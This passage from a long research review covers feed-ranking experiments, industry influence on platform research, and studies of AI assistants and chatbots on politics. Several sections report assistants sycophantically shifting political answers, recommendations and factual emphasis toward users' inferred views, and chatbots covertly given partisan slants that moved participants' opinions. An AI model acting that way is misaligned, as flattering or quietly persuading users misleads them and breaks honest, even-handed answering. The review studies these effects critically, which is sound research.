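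Under the neutral ranking, centrist articles rose to an average position of 2.4 out of 10. In the other version, the ranking shown to right-leaning people placed centrist articles at 5.5 on average and far-right articles at 3.2, up from 7.7. Clicks on extreme articles from a participant's own side rose by about 20% among both left-leaning and right-leaning people, mostly replacing clicks on centrist articles. Each person made only four choices, so most of this effect came from other people's earlier choices. An experiment that gave a few users a new ranking but kept training it on everyone else's behavior would miss much of the effect.

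The experiment measured clicks, not attitudes, and D'Ignazi and colleagues don't claim that anyone's opinions changed. They also changed two features at once and set both to extremes. Their simulations suggest that separate rankings mattered more than the reward for likes and shares, but they didn't test this on people. Participants who shared a ranking influenced one another, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of participants. There were only three rankings for each topic and version, 24 in all. If each ranking counts as one observation, that is too few for a significant result on any single topic.

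The same difficulty would affect an experiment on a real platform. The obvious design, called *graph cluster randomization*, assigns whole communities of friends to the same feed. But people in a community resemble one another, so each additional member adds less information. By the standard formula, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each community and ρ is the correlation between its members' outcomes. With communities of 100 and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is almost 6, and detecting an effect of 0.03 SD would take about 104,000 people per group instead of 17,400.

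Outside researchers can hardly run experiments that treat whole groups together. The browser extensions used in the re-ranking experiments can't change the experience of an entire group at once, according to *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to the method. Platforms can, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that platforms have long used group-level experiments to test their own products. The 2020 collaboration with Meta randomized individuals rather than groups.

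### Who decides what to test?

Working with a platform gives researchers access to the actual feed, but the company has an interest in the results. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Michael Wagner, the outside evaluator, called it "independence by permission".

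Wagner describes the partnership in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. They could not work with the raw data on individual users. One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said that providing the data would have been possible. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had concealed this or there had been a misunderstanding.

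Meta also limited what the academics could test. Some wanted to invent interventions that might reduce polarization, but the company allowed only changes such as deactivating accounts or switching to a chronological feed. Meta's researchers suggested finishing the experiments on the platform first, and told Wagner they thought these were the least likely to find large effects. Wagner acknowledges that the papers on these experiments were also the quickest to complete.

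None of this suggests that the published estimates are wrong. The academics registered their analyses in advance and had the final say over the text. An independent team that also switched users from a ranked feed to a chronological one found no effect on affective polarization, as Meta's partners had. The bigger risk is the choice of questions. The rankings that did reduce hostility came from researchers who didn't need a platform's permission. Munger (2025), in *What Did We Learn About Political Communication from the Meta2020 Partnership?*, sees a tension between the project's precise estimates and knowledge that applies more broadly.

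Industry ties are common beyond this project. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) covers 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently received funding from, collaborated with or worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Only 20% of the articles revealed a tie anywhere in the text. Ties were more common in research on why individuals share false news than in research on how platforms work as systems. That would fit a company's interest in blaming users rather than its product, but the researchers say they can't prove that funding caused the pattern. Their definition of a tie is also broad enough to include one coauthor's earlier paper with a Microsoft employee.

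Open platforms may give researchers both access and independence. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that outsiders can build and alter parts of Bluesky, including its feeds, apps and moderation services, without partnering with the company. However, Bluesky's users may not respond like Facebook's, and many of the politicians and activists they follow also write for larger platforms that rank posts differently.

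## How do AI assistants fit political answers to their users, and what choices could they offer?

Unlike a feed, an AI assistant such as ChatGPT writes a new answer for each user, so it can change the argument itself to suit the person asking. Users may also see fewer other sources to compare that answer with. People are less likely to click on links when a search gives them an AI summary, according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable*.

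*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes a model M that takes a question x and a perspective a, such as libertarianism, and produces an answer M(x, a) that follows from that perspective. This notation allows an exact comparison with feeds, because either the assistant or the user can choose the perspective. If the assistant guesses it from what the user has written, the result resembles algorithmic curation, because the system predicts what will suit the user. If the user picks it from a labelled list, the result is user-controlled curation. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats personalization as one way of steering a model to a perspective, so the two cases are technically similar.

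Both can also happen at once. A user who selects "neutral" might still get an answer that leans toward opinions they mentioned earlier, much as a chronological feed still shows posts from accounts that an algorithm once suggested.

Assistants adapt their political answers to users partly because of how companies train them. Human raters compare several answers to the same question, and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, as Timoneda (2026) explains in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*. Models therefore learn *sycophancy*, a tendency to tell users what they already believe or want to hear. A model can adjust its politics this way even if no one at the company decided it should.

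### Conversations with simulated partisans

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants adjust their answers to political views that users never state. In early 2026, they had a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek play five Americans, ranging from a left-wing activist to a right-wing populist. Each character had a confrontational, a curious and a sympathetic version. These simulated users discussed immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and with Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI.

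The assistants moved toward the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, according to the abstract of *AI Pandering*. They also recommended different news sources and books to users with different politics, though Grok suggested Fox News to a wider range of users than ChatGPT did. Grok gave 98% of its recommendations for the left-wing writer Naomi Klein to the left-wing activist, and both assistants gave more than 60% of their George Orwell recommendations to the right-wing populist.

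The agreement figures are hard to interpret. The simulated user was instructed to win the argument and ended the chat when it judged that it had won. Many of its positions were also easy to accept. For example, an assistant could, without contradicting itself, agree with both the populist's view that people have a right to question official medical claims and the mainstream liberal's view that medical professionals should determine vaccine safety.

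The factual questions at the end of each session are better evidence because their wording never changed. One question was whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT gave a direct "no" to the populist in about 60% to 70% of cases, compared with more than 85% for centrists and liberals. In the softer answers, it typically acknowledged "concerns" before stating that investigations had found no evidence, so the difference was mostly in emphasis. ChatGPT's written answers about the cause of global warming and the harms of vaccines did not vary with the user's politics.

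Bisbee and colleagues regard their estimates as upper limits, since real people express their politics less clearly and consistently than a model playing a character. They also examined 7,674 political conversations between real users and older versions of ChatGPT, scoring the user's and ChatGPT's vocabulary from −1 (liberal terms such as "undocumented worker") to +1 (conservative terms such as "illegal immigrant"). When the user's score was one point higher, ChatGPT's was about 0.32 higher. This suggests that some adaptation happens outside the laboratory, but repeating someone's term is also a common way to be understood and doesn't require sharing their view.

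### Telling a model the user's politics

Soares, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, tested more models with a simpler method. They used AI to help write 56 pairs of opposing left-wing and right-wing statements about Brazilian politics, and asked 21 models to rate each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). For each pair, they subtracted the left-wing statement's rating from the right-wing statement's rating to get a position from −4 (left) to +4 (right). For example, a model that rates the right-wing statement +1 and the left-wing one −1 scores +2.

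The researchers then added a sentence to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to tell each model that the user identified with the political left or right. All 21 models shifted toward the user. Without this information, 20 had scored on the left, but most crossed to the right for a right-wing user. These shifts were often larger than the differences between models. They were largest on the economy and security, and smallest on democratic institutions and on corruption and justice. A model's size did not predict how far it moved.

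This experiment measures how models respond to politics that users declare, not politics that models infer. The system prompt contained only the user's politics, which the models could have taken as a hint to consider them. The models also had to answer with one of five phrases, so they could choose "neutral" but could not explain both sides. *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026), an article from the agency that funded the research, adds that the models leave out facts that conflict with the user's views, but one-phrase answers can't show that.

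### Which users get an opinion?

Timoneda examined separately whether an assistant takes a position and which position it takes, two decisions that average scores combine. The experiment had 7,500 conversations with six systems. In most conversations, a scripted user revealed opinions on a topic over several messages, then asked a direct question and pressed twice for an answer. The scripts differed only in the opinions, which Timoneda assigned at random.

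The table shows the results for "So should abortion be legal?" The last column gives the lowest and highest average answers across user types, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

| System | Answers that took no position | Range of average positions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
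| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 92% | Few answers, moderate on average |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 100% | None |

Every system that took positions shifted them toward the user's views, but from different starting points. GPT-5.5 gave strongly liberal users a clearly pro-choice answer and strongly conservative ones a compromise. Grok's answers ranged from moderate for liberals to firmly anti-abortion for conservatives. Claude's main asymmetry was in how often it took a position, which it did in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3% of its answers to everyone else. The ranges for systems that rarely took a position are uncertain because they rest on few answers.

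In this study, a *refusal* includes any answer that describes both sides and endorses neither. Gemma is counted as refusing every time, although its first reply was usually a long account of both sides. A user who wanted an even-handed summary would consider the same reply a success.

All six systems sided with the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so their restraint on abortion doesn't come from an inability to tailor answers. Their answers on some other political topics also changed little with the user's views. All six condemned Nazism to a user who sympathized with it, and four gave climate skeptics nearly the same answer as everyone else. Gemma avoided taking a position in about half of its answers to skeptics, and Grok sided with them in roughly a quarter.

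An assistant's behavior can change without users noticing. In February 2026, Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, but by July, Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. If answers without a position count as 5, the overall average barely moved, from 5.10 to 4.72, so anyone looking only at the average would have missed the change.

Timoneda tested the models through developer interfaces or on local computers. Consumer apps could behave differently because they add their own instructions and may remember past conversations. GPT-5.5 and Claude scored the answers, including their own, but the main results held when using either model's scores alone.

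These findings complicate the common practice of giving an assistant a single political score. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) points out that even a standard questionnaire may not reveal a model's own position, because the model might infer what sort of person gives chatbots political questionnaires and answer to suit that person.

### Four ways to handle a political question

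Sorensen and colleagues define three ways for a system to serve people who disagree. *Overton pluralism*, named after the "Overton window" of ideas the public considers acceptable, means presenting every reasonable answer to a question. *Steerable pluralism* means being able to answer faithfully from one perspective. *Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a particular population would, which is useful for simulating public opinion. If a user asked about the death penalty, an Overton-pluralistic assistant would cover the main arguments for and against it. A steerable one could argue for abolition if the user wanted that.

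**One even-handed answer** is the simplest form of Overton pluralism. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, surveyed people's views of AI answers with two colleagues. He reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers that seemed unslanted than to answers that leaned either way. The researchers also found that a small change to the prompt could make many models more neutral and more trusted, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. But Hall acknowledges that people who rate a neutral answer highly in a survey may still return more often to an assistant that agrees with them.

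An even-handed answer can also create false balance. In February 2024, Google's Gemini gave no verdict on whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more. An assistant has to separate questions with a well-supported answer from those that depend on values, and someone has to decide which questions belong in each group. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, but they note that this is difficult for current models.

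An assistant could show **several viewpoints side by side**, which would make disagreement more visible. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* that a single confident voice encourages people to accept an answer without examining it, while separate characters force them to compare. Their mock-up has a skeptic, an optimist, a fact checker and a philosopher, which represent ways of approaching a question rather than political camps. The designers of a partisan version would have to choose which camps to include.

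Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment in which several AI agents with distinct stances shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did. They warn that a one-sided panel of agents could add pressure to conform. They base their case for such panels on a review of other research, not on a test with users. Hall thinks people may find it frustrating to read several answers at once.

**A perspective the user picks** is a form of steerable pluralism. Hall's prototype for *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* first gives a neutral answer, then offers a menu of political viewpoints. The same model produces every answer, and only its instructions change. Users could instead choose a viewpoint before they ask anything. This would make the choice more deliberate, but most conversations with assistants aren't political, and people might forget which setting they had chosen.

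Someone also has to write the perspectives. Hall suggests that companies could work with political groups, which could confirm that a perspective represents them fairly, or they could let anyone publish one in a marketplace. A marketplace would offer more variety, but it would need a way to rank its entries. If a company ranked them by popularity or predicted engagement, an algorithm would again be curating political content, this time by deciding which perspectives people notice before they choose one.

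**A separate partisan product** makes a political perspective part of its brand. American newspapers offer a precedent. In 1870, almost 90% of urban dailies that covered politics advertised their ties to a party, according to research Hall cites. Current examples include Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab, and to some extent Grok, which xAI's leadership promoted as an alternative to "woke" assistants.

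So far, an assistant's reputation is a poor guide to which way it will lean on a given political question. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post test in which both Grok and Arya leaned left more often than not. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. Timoneda found that Grok's positions on abortion leaned conservative, but the two results may not conflict, because the tests used different questions and Timoneda's users had revealed their views first.

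### Should assistants offer a menu?

Hall argues that a menu is better than quiet personalization because users can see the slant and compare it with others. He also thinks assistants are bad at guessing what people want from a political question. A user may be ambivalent, angry or just testing an argument, and a model that favors pleasing answers will drift toward agreement in every case. He cites an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Hall receives consulting income from Meta, which makes AI models, and from the investment firm a16z crypto.

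A second argument concerns who sets the values. Sorensen and colleagues note that a model with one fixed outlook is less useful to people who don't share it, and they favor letting users steer within an acceptable range. A menu would make the company's influence easier to see, though the company would still write the default and decide what is acceptable. Timoneda's comparison of Grok versions shows why this visibility matters, because users had no way of knowing that other people were getting different treatment or that it had changed.

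Critics worry that tailored answers could create echo chambers, and labeling the answers honestly doesn't solve that problem. A conservative who always picks the conservative setting could hear as little from liberals as one whose assistant guessed their politics. Soares and colleagues want assistants to present several well-supported perspectives and separate facts from value judgments instead of acting as "partisan allies". They object to sycophancy, but their objection would apply equally to a menu of political settings that people used only to hear their own side. In Fortune (2025), the researcher Sarah Cen recommends starting with a fairly generic answer and letting the conversation develop from there, which is close to Hall's neutral-first prototype.

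Hall acknowledges that settings people choose in advance could create echo chambers. Offering the menu after a neutral answer reduces the risk, since everyone sees the neutral version first. But he concedes that users may rarely open the menu, which would leave nearly everyone with the default. The low use of unprompted controls on social media makes this likely.

The other main objection is that fitting an answer to a user's values may also change how it presents the facts. A perspective on taxes can legitimately put growth ahead of equality, but it shouldn't change the stated cost of a tax cut. ChatGPT's softer answers to the populist about illegal voting show that a model can change the impression a fact gives without stating anything false. Answers on climate change and vaccines stayed stable, so such shifts aren't inevitable. A company could test for them by asking the same factual questions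 under every setting and checking whether the answers or their stated certainty change.

An answer written from a political perspective could be accurate and still oversimplify the views of people who hold that perspective. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can have this effect. A "conservative" setting, for example, might group religious traditionalists with libertarians who disagree with them about abortion, drugs and immigration. Narrower labels would help, but they would make the menu longer and harder to use.

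### Company policies and US rules

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behavior in the Model Spec. The December 2025 version, in force when Timoneda collected the data, has sections on politics headed "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits". Anthropic says it aims to be even-handed, and in November 2025 it published scores comparing its models with competitors' on even-handedness and refusal rates. Neither document explains how an assistant should treat a user whose politics it has inferred, which is the behavior Timoneda measured. The companies' own tests can also miss this behavior. OpenAI varies the slant of the question and Anthropic requests opposing positions, but neither simulates a longer conversation in which a user's views gradually emerge.

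An assistant that is neutral by default can still write from a political perspective on request. ChatGPT users can already give it standing instructions on how to respond, and could use these to ask for a political viewpoint. This gives users some control, but the instructions field starts empty, so they have to think of the idea and describe the perspective themselves. In comments to La Banca, Zanoni Dias, one of the researchers behind the Brazilian study, instead recommends asking for a neutral analysis with arguments on both sides.

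US President Trump has signed an executive order calling for neutral chatbots, as Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* notes. The July 2025 order applies directly only to language models that federal agencies buy, but it can still influence public products because a company may prefer to maintain one version of its model.

Guidance that followed in December 2025 calls for models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral by default. Under it, developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user" (quoted by Hall). A labelled menu fits this exception well, since the user asks for the perspective and can see it.

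Unannounced personalization is harder to classify. A company might argue that a user who spends ten minutes criticizing immigration has prompted a conservative answer without asking for one. The rule also covers only judgments that developers encode on purpose, but a model can become sycophantic through training that nobody meant to be political.

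## What happened when readers could pick the slant of AI-written news?

The closest test so far of letting people choose a political perspective used a news app, not a chatbot. In *News Customization with AI*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025) let readers switch political stories between neutral, liberal and conservative versions. Democrats and Republicans each spent about a quarter of their time on their own side's version and almost none on the other side's. The choice had no detectable effect on polarization or knowledge. But it shifted only a few minutes of the average partisan's reading over ten days, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of an assistant that someone might use for years.

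### One story, three versions

The app, TailorMadeTimes, took about 112 stories a day from the Associated Press and used OpenAI's GPT-4o models to rewrite them. The default version, called Regular, was a neutral summary of around 300 words. Sliders could make the stories more liberal or conservative, more positive or negative, more entertaining, or simpler, but users could apply only one of these changes at a time. The sliders did not affect which stories the app showed.

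The app did not allow some changes. For example, it did not offer political versions of sports and lifestyle stories, or more entertaining versions of stories about a death.

The table paraphrases parts of one February 2025 story about Republican lawmakers who objected to some cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk then led.

| Part of the story | Neutral | Liberal | Conservative |
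|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | Republicans resist parts of Trump's reforms | Both parties criticize Trump's plan as overreach | Republicans weigh support for the reforms against local concerns |
| Elon Musk | A billionaire | A billionaire | A prominent entrepreneur |
| Jerry Moran, a Republican senator, on food aid | Fears that disruption will leave American produce to spoil | Fears that reckless cuts will put produce at risk and worsen hunger abroad | Sees possible difficulties in distributing American produce |
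| Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader | Accuses the administration of bypassing Congress | Makes the same accusation and points to the erosion of democratic norms | Predictably makes an accusation that Democrats often make |

The versions differ mostly in adjectives and emphasis, but also in content. The conservative version leaves out the risk that food would spoil, and the liberal version has Moran warning about hunger abroad, which the neutral version doesn't mention.

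### Did the facts stay the same?

The researchers told the models not to omit or invent facts, then checked 59,092 article versions. A language model broke each version into single factual claims and sorted them into core facts, which cover who did what and why it matters, and supplementary facts. A program then compared the meanings of sentences to check whether each core fact in the neutral version also appeared in the rewrite. If it found no match, another model, GPT-5, read the whole rewrite to confirm that the fact was missing. The researchers also ran the comparison in reverse to catch facts that a rewrite had added.

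The conservative versions kept 96.8% of the neutral versions' core facts, and the liberal versions kept 98.0%. About 4% of the core facts in each kind of slanted version had no match in the neutral one. Dates, percentages and other numbers matched more than 99% of the time.

This is good evidence that the versions described the same events. However, the check excluded supplementary facts by design, and choosing which details to include is one of the main ways to slant a story. In the DOGE example, Chopra and colleagues list five core facts and 17 supplementary ones. The risk of spoiled food is supplementary, so leaving it out would not have counted as an omission.

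The slant was detectable but fairly mild. In a separate survey, 1,169 people compared rewritten articles with the neutral versions, without labels. About 70% correctly identified the liberal and conservative rewrites, when guessing would have given 50%. If everyone who missed the slant guessed, only about 40% of people noticed it (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7).

### Did people want the sliders?

In December 2024, the researchers offered the app to 5,005 people in an online survey. They told a random third about an app with AI-written news and told the rest that it also had sliders. The download rate was 6.8% without sliders and 9.6% with them, an increase of about 40%. The rate did not detectably differ between offers that included a political slider (9.4%) and offers that included an option to remove opinion from articles (9.7%).

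The sliders attracted some people, but more than 90% still declined the app. Those who downloaded it spent an average of about two minutes on it the first day, and use fell quickly after that.

### Ten paid days and ten unpaid ones

With so little voluntary use, the main experiment had to pay people to read. The 3,478 participants were Americans from an online survey panel who had said they were interested in an AI news app. They learned about the sliders only after downloading it and logging in, so the sliders couldn't affect who joined. The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups:

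- 747 people got the sliders, including the political one.
- 718 people got the same sliders, but with a "Facts Only" option instead of the political one.
- 2,013 people, the control group, got no sliders. Each saw every story in one of the eight versions, chosen at random. The version had no label, and they didn't know that others existed.

For ten days, participants earned a dollar for each day they read at least three articles. They earned nothing extra for using the sliders. They could then keep using the app for ten more days without pay. The researchers surveyed them after each period.

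The original registration, *AI Customization and the Market for News* (Chopra 2024), planned for 2,500 participants and had no Facts Only option. The first round, in October and November 2024, drew only 1,439 people, so the researchers ran a second round in early 2025 and added the option then. The timing slightly complicates comparisons between the two sets of sliders, because more than half of the people with the political slider used the app around the 2024 election, while everyone with Facts Only used it around the start of Trump's second term.

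### What people picked

During the paid period, people with the political slider divided their time as follows:

| Setting | Share of time |
|---|---|
| Regular (neutral default) | 37% |
| Liberal | 17% |
| Entertaining | 14% |
| Less complex | 12% |
| More positive | 10% |
| Conservative | 8% |
| More negative | 2% |

The liberal setting was more popular overall partly because the sample had more Democrats. Democrats spent 24% of their time in the liberal setting, and Republicans spent 25% in the conservative one. Both groups spent a little under 40% in the neutral default. The Republican figures come from only about 190 people.

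Hardly anyone used the slider to see how the other side would tell a story. Democrats used the conservative setting less than any other setting, including the negative one. Facebook users with a one-click tool for revising their news sources did add outlets from the other side, but a new outlet can bring new stories, while this slider reworded the same story.

People who don't vote had little interest in slant. They spent 8% of their time on the political settings, compared with 27% for voters. The share of their time they spent on the entertaining and simpler versions was about twice that of voters. There were only 105 nonvoters, but the pattern fits Prior's argument that people who prefer entertainment are more likely to avoid politics than to take in one side of it.

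Where Facts Only replaced the political slider, people spent 46% of their time on it, and the neutral default's share fell to 18%. Chopra and colleagues conclude that most people want neutral news and weren't just leaving the default in place. Their conclusion is reasonable because people had to move a slider to get Facts Only. Democrats and Republicans used Facts Only about equally.

But nobody had both options, so the experiment can't show how many of the people who chose their own side's version would have preferred Facts Only, or the reverse. The label itself may also have attracted readers. In the September 2025 version of the paper, Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that choosing Facts Only may have helped people feel good about themselves. Without the label, the same version was only slightly more popular than average. During the unpaid days, it accounted for 21% of reading time across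 the six control versions in that comparison, when an equal split would have been 17%.

Some readers may also have chosen their own side's version to correct for bias they saw in the news, rather than to hear agreement. Those who had said beforehand that the news was too conservative spent more time in the liberal setting, and those who had called it too liberal spent more time in the conservative one. A conservative who thinks the Associated Press leans left, for example, might see the conservative version as a correction. The experiment can't separate these two motives.

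Readers' preferences were fairly stable. People moved the sliders much less after the first few days. Only 390 of the 747 people with the political slider kept using the app in the unpaid period, but they divided their time much as they had before.

### Were they happier with the news?

People with the political slider were 0.09 SD more satisfied with the news they had read than the control group. The published p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.17. The gain was 0.19 SD for people with Facts Only, but the difference between the two gains was not statistically significant.

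These gains depend heavily on the comparison group, which included people assigned only negative or only conservative news. Readers of the conservative, negative, positive and entertaining versions were about 0.2 SD less satisfied than people with the political slider. But readers assigned the neutral default, the simpler version or Facts Only were about as satisfied as people who could choose. The sliders helped mostly by letting people avoid versions they disliked, which a platform with a neutral default wouldn't impose on them. The study could still have missed a small benefit over the default, because only 261 people in the control group received that version.

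The sliders also had a cost. People who had them found the app about 0.2 SD more complex.

### The null results on polarization and knowledge

After the ten paid days, the researchers measured affective polarization with a feeling thermometer and a hypothetical donation task. They measured issue polarization with questions on trade, police violence, sexual harassment, immigration and gun control. The knowledge quiz had 15 questions about stories from the app, and participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer given within 20 seconds. The control group got about eight right.

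Neither set of sliders had a significant effect on any of the three outcomes. Chopra and colleagues describe the effects as close to zero and precisely estimated, but show them only in a chart, without the numbers. About 570 people with the political slider and 1,540 in the control group answered this survey, which implies a margin of error of roughly 0.10 SD for knowledge. For polarization, the researchers could adjust for people's earlier answers, which would cut the margin to about 0.06 SD if the correlation between earlier and later answers was 0.8.

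That is precise enough to rule out a large effect, but not one as small as those found in experiments on feeds. Again assuming a standard deviation of 40 degrees, the margin is about 2.4 degrees on the thermometer, which is larger than the effect found in either re-ranking experiment.

Chopra and colleagues argue that their null results match earlier research, and support this with a pooled analysis of experiments on news and social media that also found average effects near zero. But according to their appendix, the analysis left out experiments without comparable standardized estimates, including Bail and colleagues' Twitter experiment and Broockman and Kalla's CNN experiment, which both found changes in attitudes. The pooled averages may therefore make news look less influential than it is.

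### How much did people's reading change?

People used the app for about four minutes a day during the paid period. If they spent a quarter of that time in their own side's setting, that comes to about one minute a day, or ten minutes in total. This estimate is slightly too high because it includes time spent on sports and lifestyle stories, which had no political version.

The difference from the control group was smaller still. By chance, about a quarter of the control group received versions from only one side (237 people only liberal, 254 only conservative). People with the political slider also spent a quarter of their time on slanted versions. The two groups therefore read about the same amount of slanted news on average, and the slider mainly changed which side it came from. The table shows what this means for a typical Democrat or Republican who reads for four minutes a day.

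| Version | With the political slider | Control group average |
|---|---|---|
| Own side's | 1 minute | ½ minute |
| Other side's | Almost none | ½ minute |
| All others | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |

Over ten days, the slider added about five minutes of news slanted toward a person's own side and removed about five minutes slanted the other way. This is unlikely to have measurably changed how people felt about a political party.

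A minute a day is not trivial compared with how little political content most people see. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) cites a smartphone study in which the median participant saw election-related terms for only 21 seconds a day during the 2024 US campaign. But participants in the app experiment presumably still saw news elsewhere, which the slider did not change.

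A company deciding whether to let readers choose a political slant would learn more from comparing people who had the slider with people who received only the neutral default. Chopra and colleagues also compared the slider groups with each control version separately, and again found no effect on polarization. But only about 200 people with the neutral default would have answered the survey, so the margin of error for the comparison with them is roughly 0.16 SD without adjusting for earlier answers.

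Chopra and colleagues argue that this check rules out some control versions having raised polarization while others lowered it. But effects could still cancel out within a single version. If the liberal version made Democrats more hostile to Republicans but made Republicans less hostile to Democrats, its average effect could be zero.

### What fixed facts leave out

TailorMadeTimes gave its liberal and conservative readers the same stories with the same core facts, so if their attitudes had changed, the cause would have been how the app told the stories rather than which stories it covered. But this design also removed selective coverage, which may be the most powerful part of partisan news and which Broockman and Kalla think explains their CNN results.

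The null result for knowledge is even less surprising given that the quiz covered stories available to everyone, all versions contained nearly the same core facts, and the payments kept reading time about equal. The sliders could have raised scores only if people understood or remembered their preferred version better.

Capozza and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the app experiment, distinguish between choosing which articles a reader sees, changing how they are packaged, and rewriting their text, and note that the three may have different benefits and harms. The app rewrote articles but did not change which ones readers saw. An assistant with a political setting would probably do more, since it has to decide which facts and arguments to include and can respond when the user objects, as chatbots did in experiments on persuasion. If a user asked whether DOGE was a success, an assistant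 with a conservative setting might begin with canceled contracts and one with a liberal setting might begin with lost research grants, and both answers could be accurate.

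## How far do chatbots change political views and knowledge?

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that one conversation with a persuasive chatbot moved people's views on a policy by 0.36 standard deviations (SD), roughly ten times the effect of new feed rankings on feelings toward the other party. But when they told a chatbot to work its arguments quietly into eight weeks of everyday use, views moved by only 0.03 SD.

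Most other experiments involve something close to a single conversation. Their results depend on whether researchers told the chatbot to take a side, agree with the user or argue back.

### Chatbots with an assigned slant

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats discuss politics with a chatbot running GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. According to GeekWire, the researchers did not tell participants that they had set the chatbot to answer neutrally, as a "radical left U.S. Democrat", or as a "radical right U.S. Republican".

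In the first task, people used the chatbot to learn about two obscure issues, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, which restricts imports of harmful plants and animals. They rated their support on a seven-point scale before and after exchanging about five messages with it. The table compares each slanted version of the chatbot with the neutral one. Negative numbers mean a more liberal shift and positive numbers a more conservative one.

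| Issue and participants | Liberal chatbot | Conservative chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative cause, Democrats | −0.85 | +0.98 |
| Conservative cause, Republicans | −0.79 | +0.19 (not significant) |
| Liberal cause, Democrats | +0.01 (not significant) | +1.44 |
| Liberal cause, Republicans | +0.20 (not significant) | +1.42 |

The numbers are log-odds, so a value of 0.98 means the conservative chatbot multiplied the odds of a more conservative shift by e^0.98, or about 2.7.

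People's views shifted toward a chatbot's partisan slant even when it favored the other party. Fisher and colleagues think that where the chatbots had no effect, views had little room to shift. Republicans already supported the conservative causes, and even the neutral chatbot made people in both parties more favorable to the liberal ones.

In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing $100 among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. After discussing their budgets with the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education by an average of $5.70 and gave veterans' services $5.50 more. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut public safety by an average of $6.60 and gave education $5.00 more. According to the paper's discussion, people shifted even more with a chatbot from their own side, but each party's largest shifts, given above, came from talking to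 the other side's chatbot.

These are sizeable changes for such short conversations. But the chatbots played political radicals, most participants had no firm views on the obscure issues, and Fisher and colleagues measured only the immediate effect.

Slanted text can also influence people without any conversation. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's entries, while others read accurate summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked to write either plainly or with a liberal or conservative slant.

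Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 on related questions about strikes and school curricula, and readers of the plain AI summaries averaged 3.57, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The liberal version moved people of all political leanings to the left, but the conservative version mainly moved people who were already conservative. Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, said he would probably have found no effect if he had picked famous events, because people's opinions on those are firmer.

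A chatbot can therefore have a political effect that nobody asked for. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) reports a similar result from the 2024 US presidential campaign. Three language models favored Joe Biden in conversations with voters, who leaned more toward him after five exchanges.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

A sycophantic chatbot agrees with whoever is using it, so it might push left-leaning and right-leaning users further apart. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 3,285 people.

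In the first experiment, described by Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to affirm one group's views and question another's, and gave it no instructions for a third. A control group chatted about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and health care.

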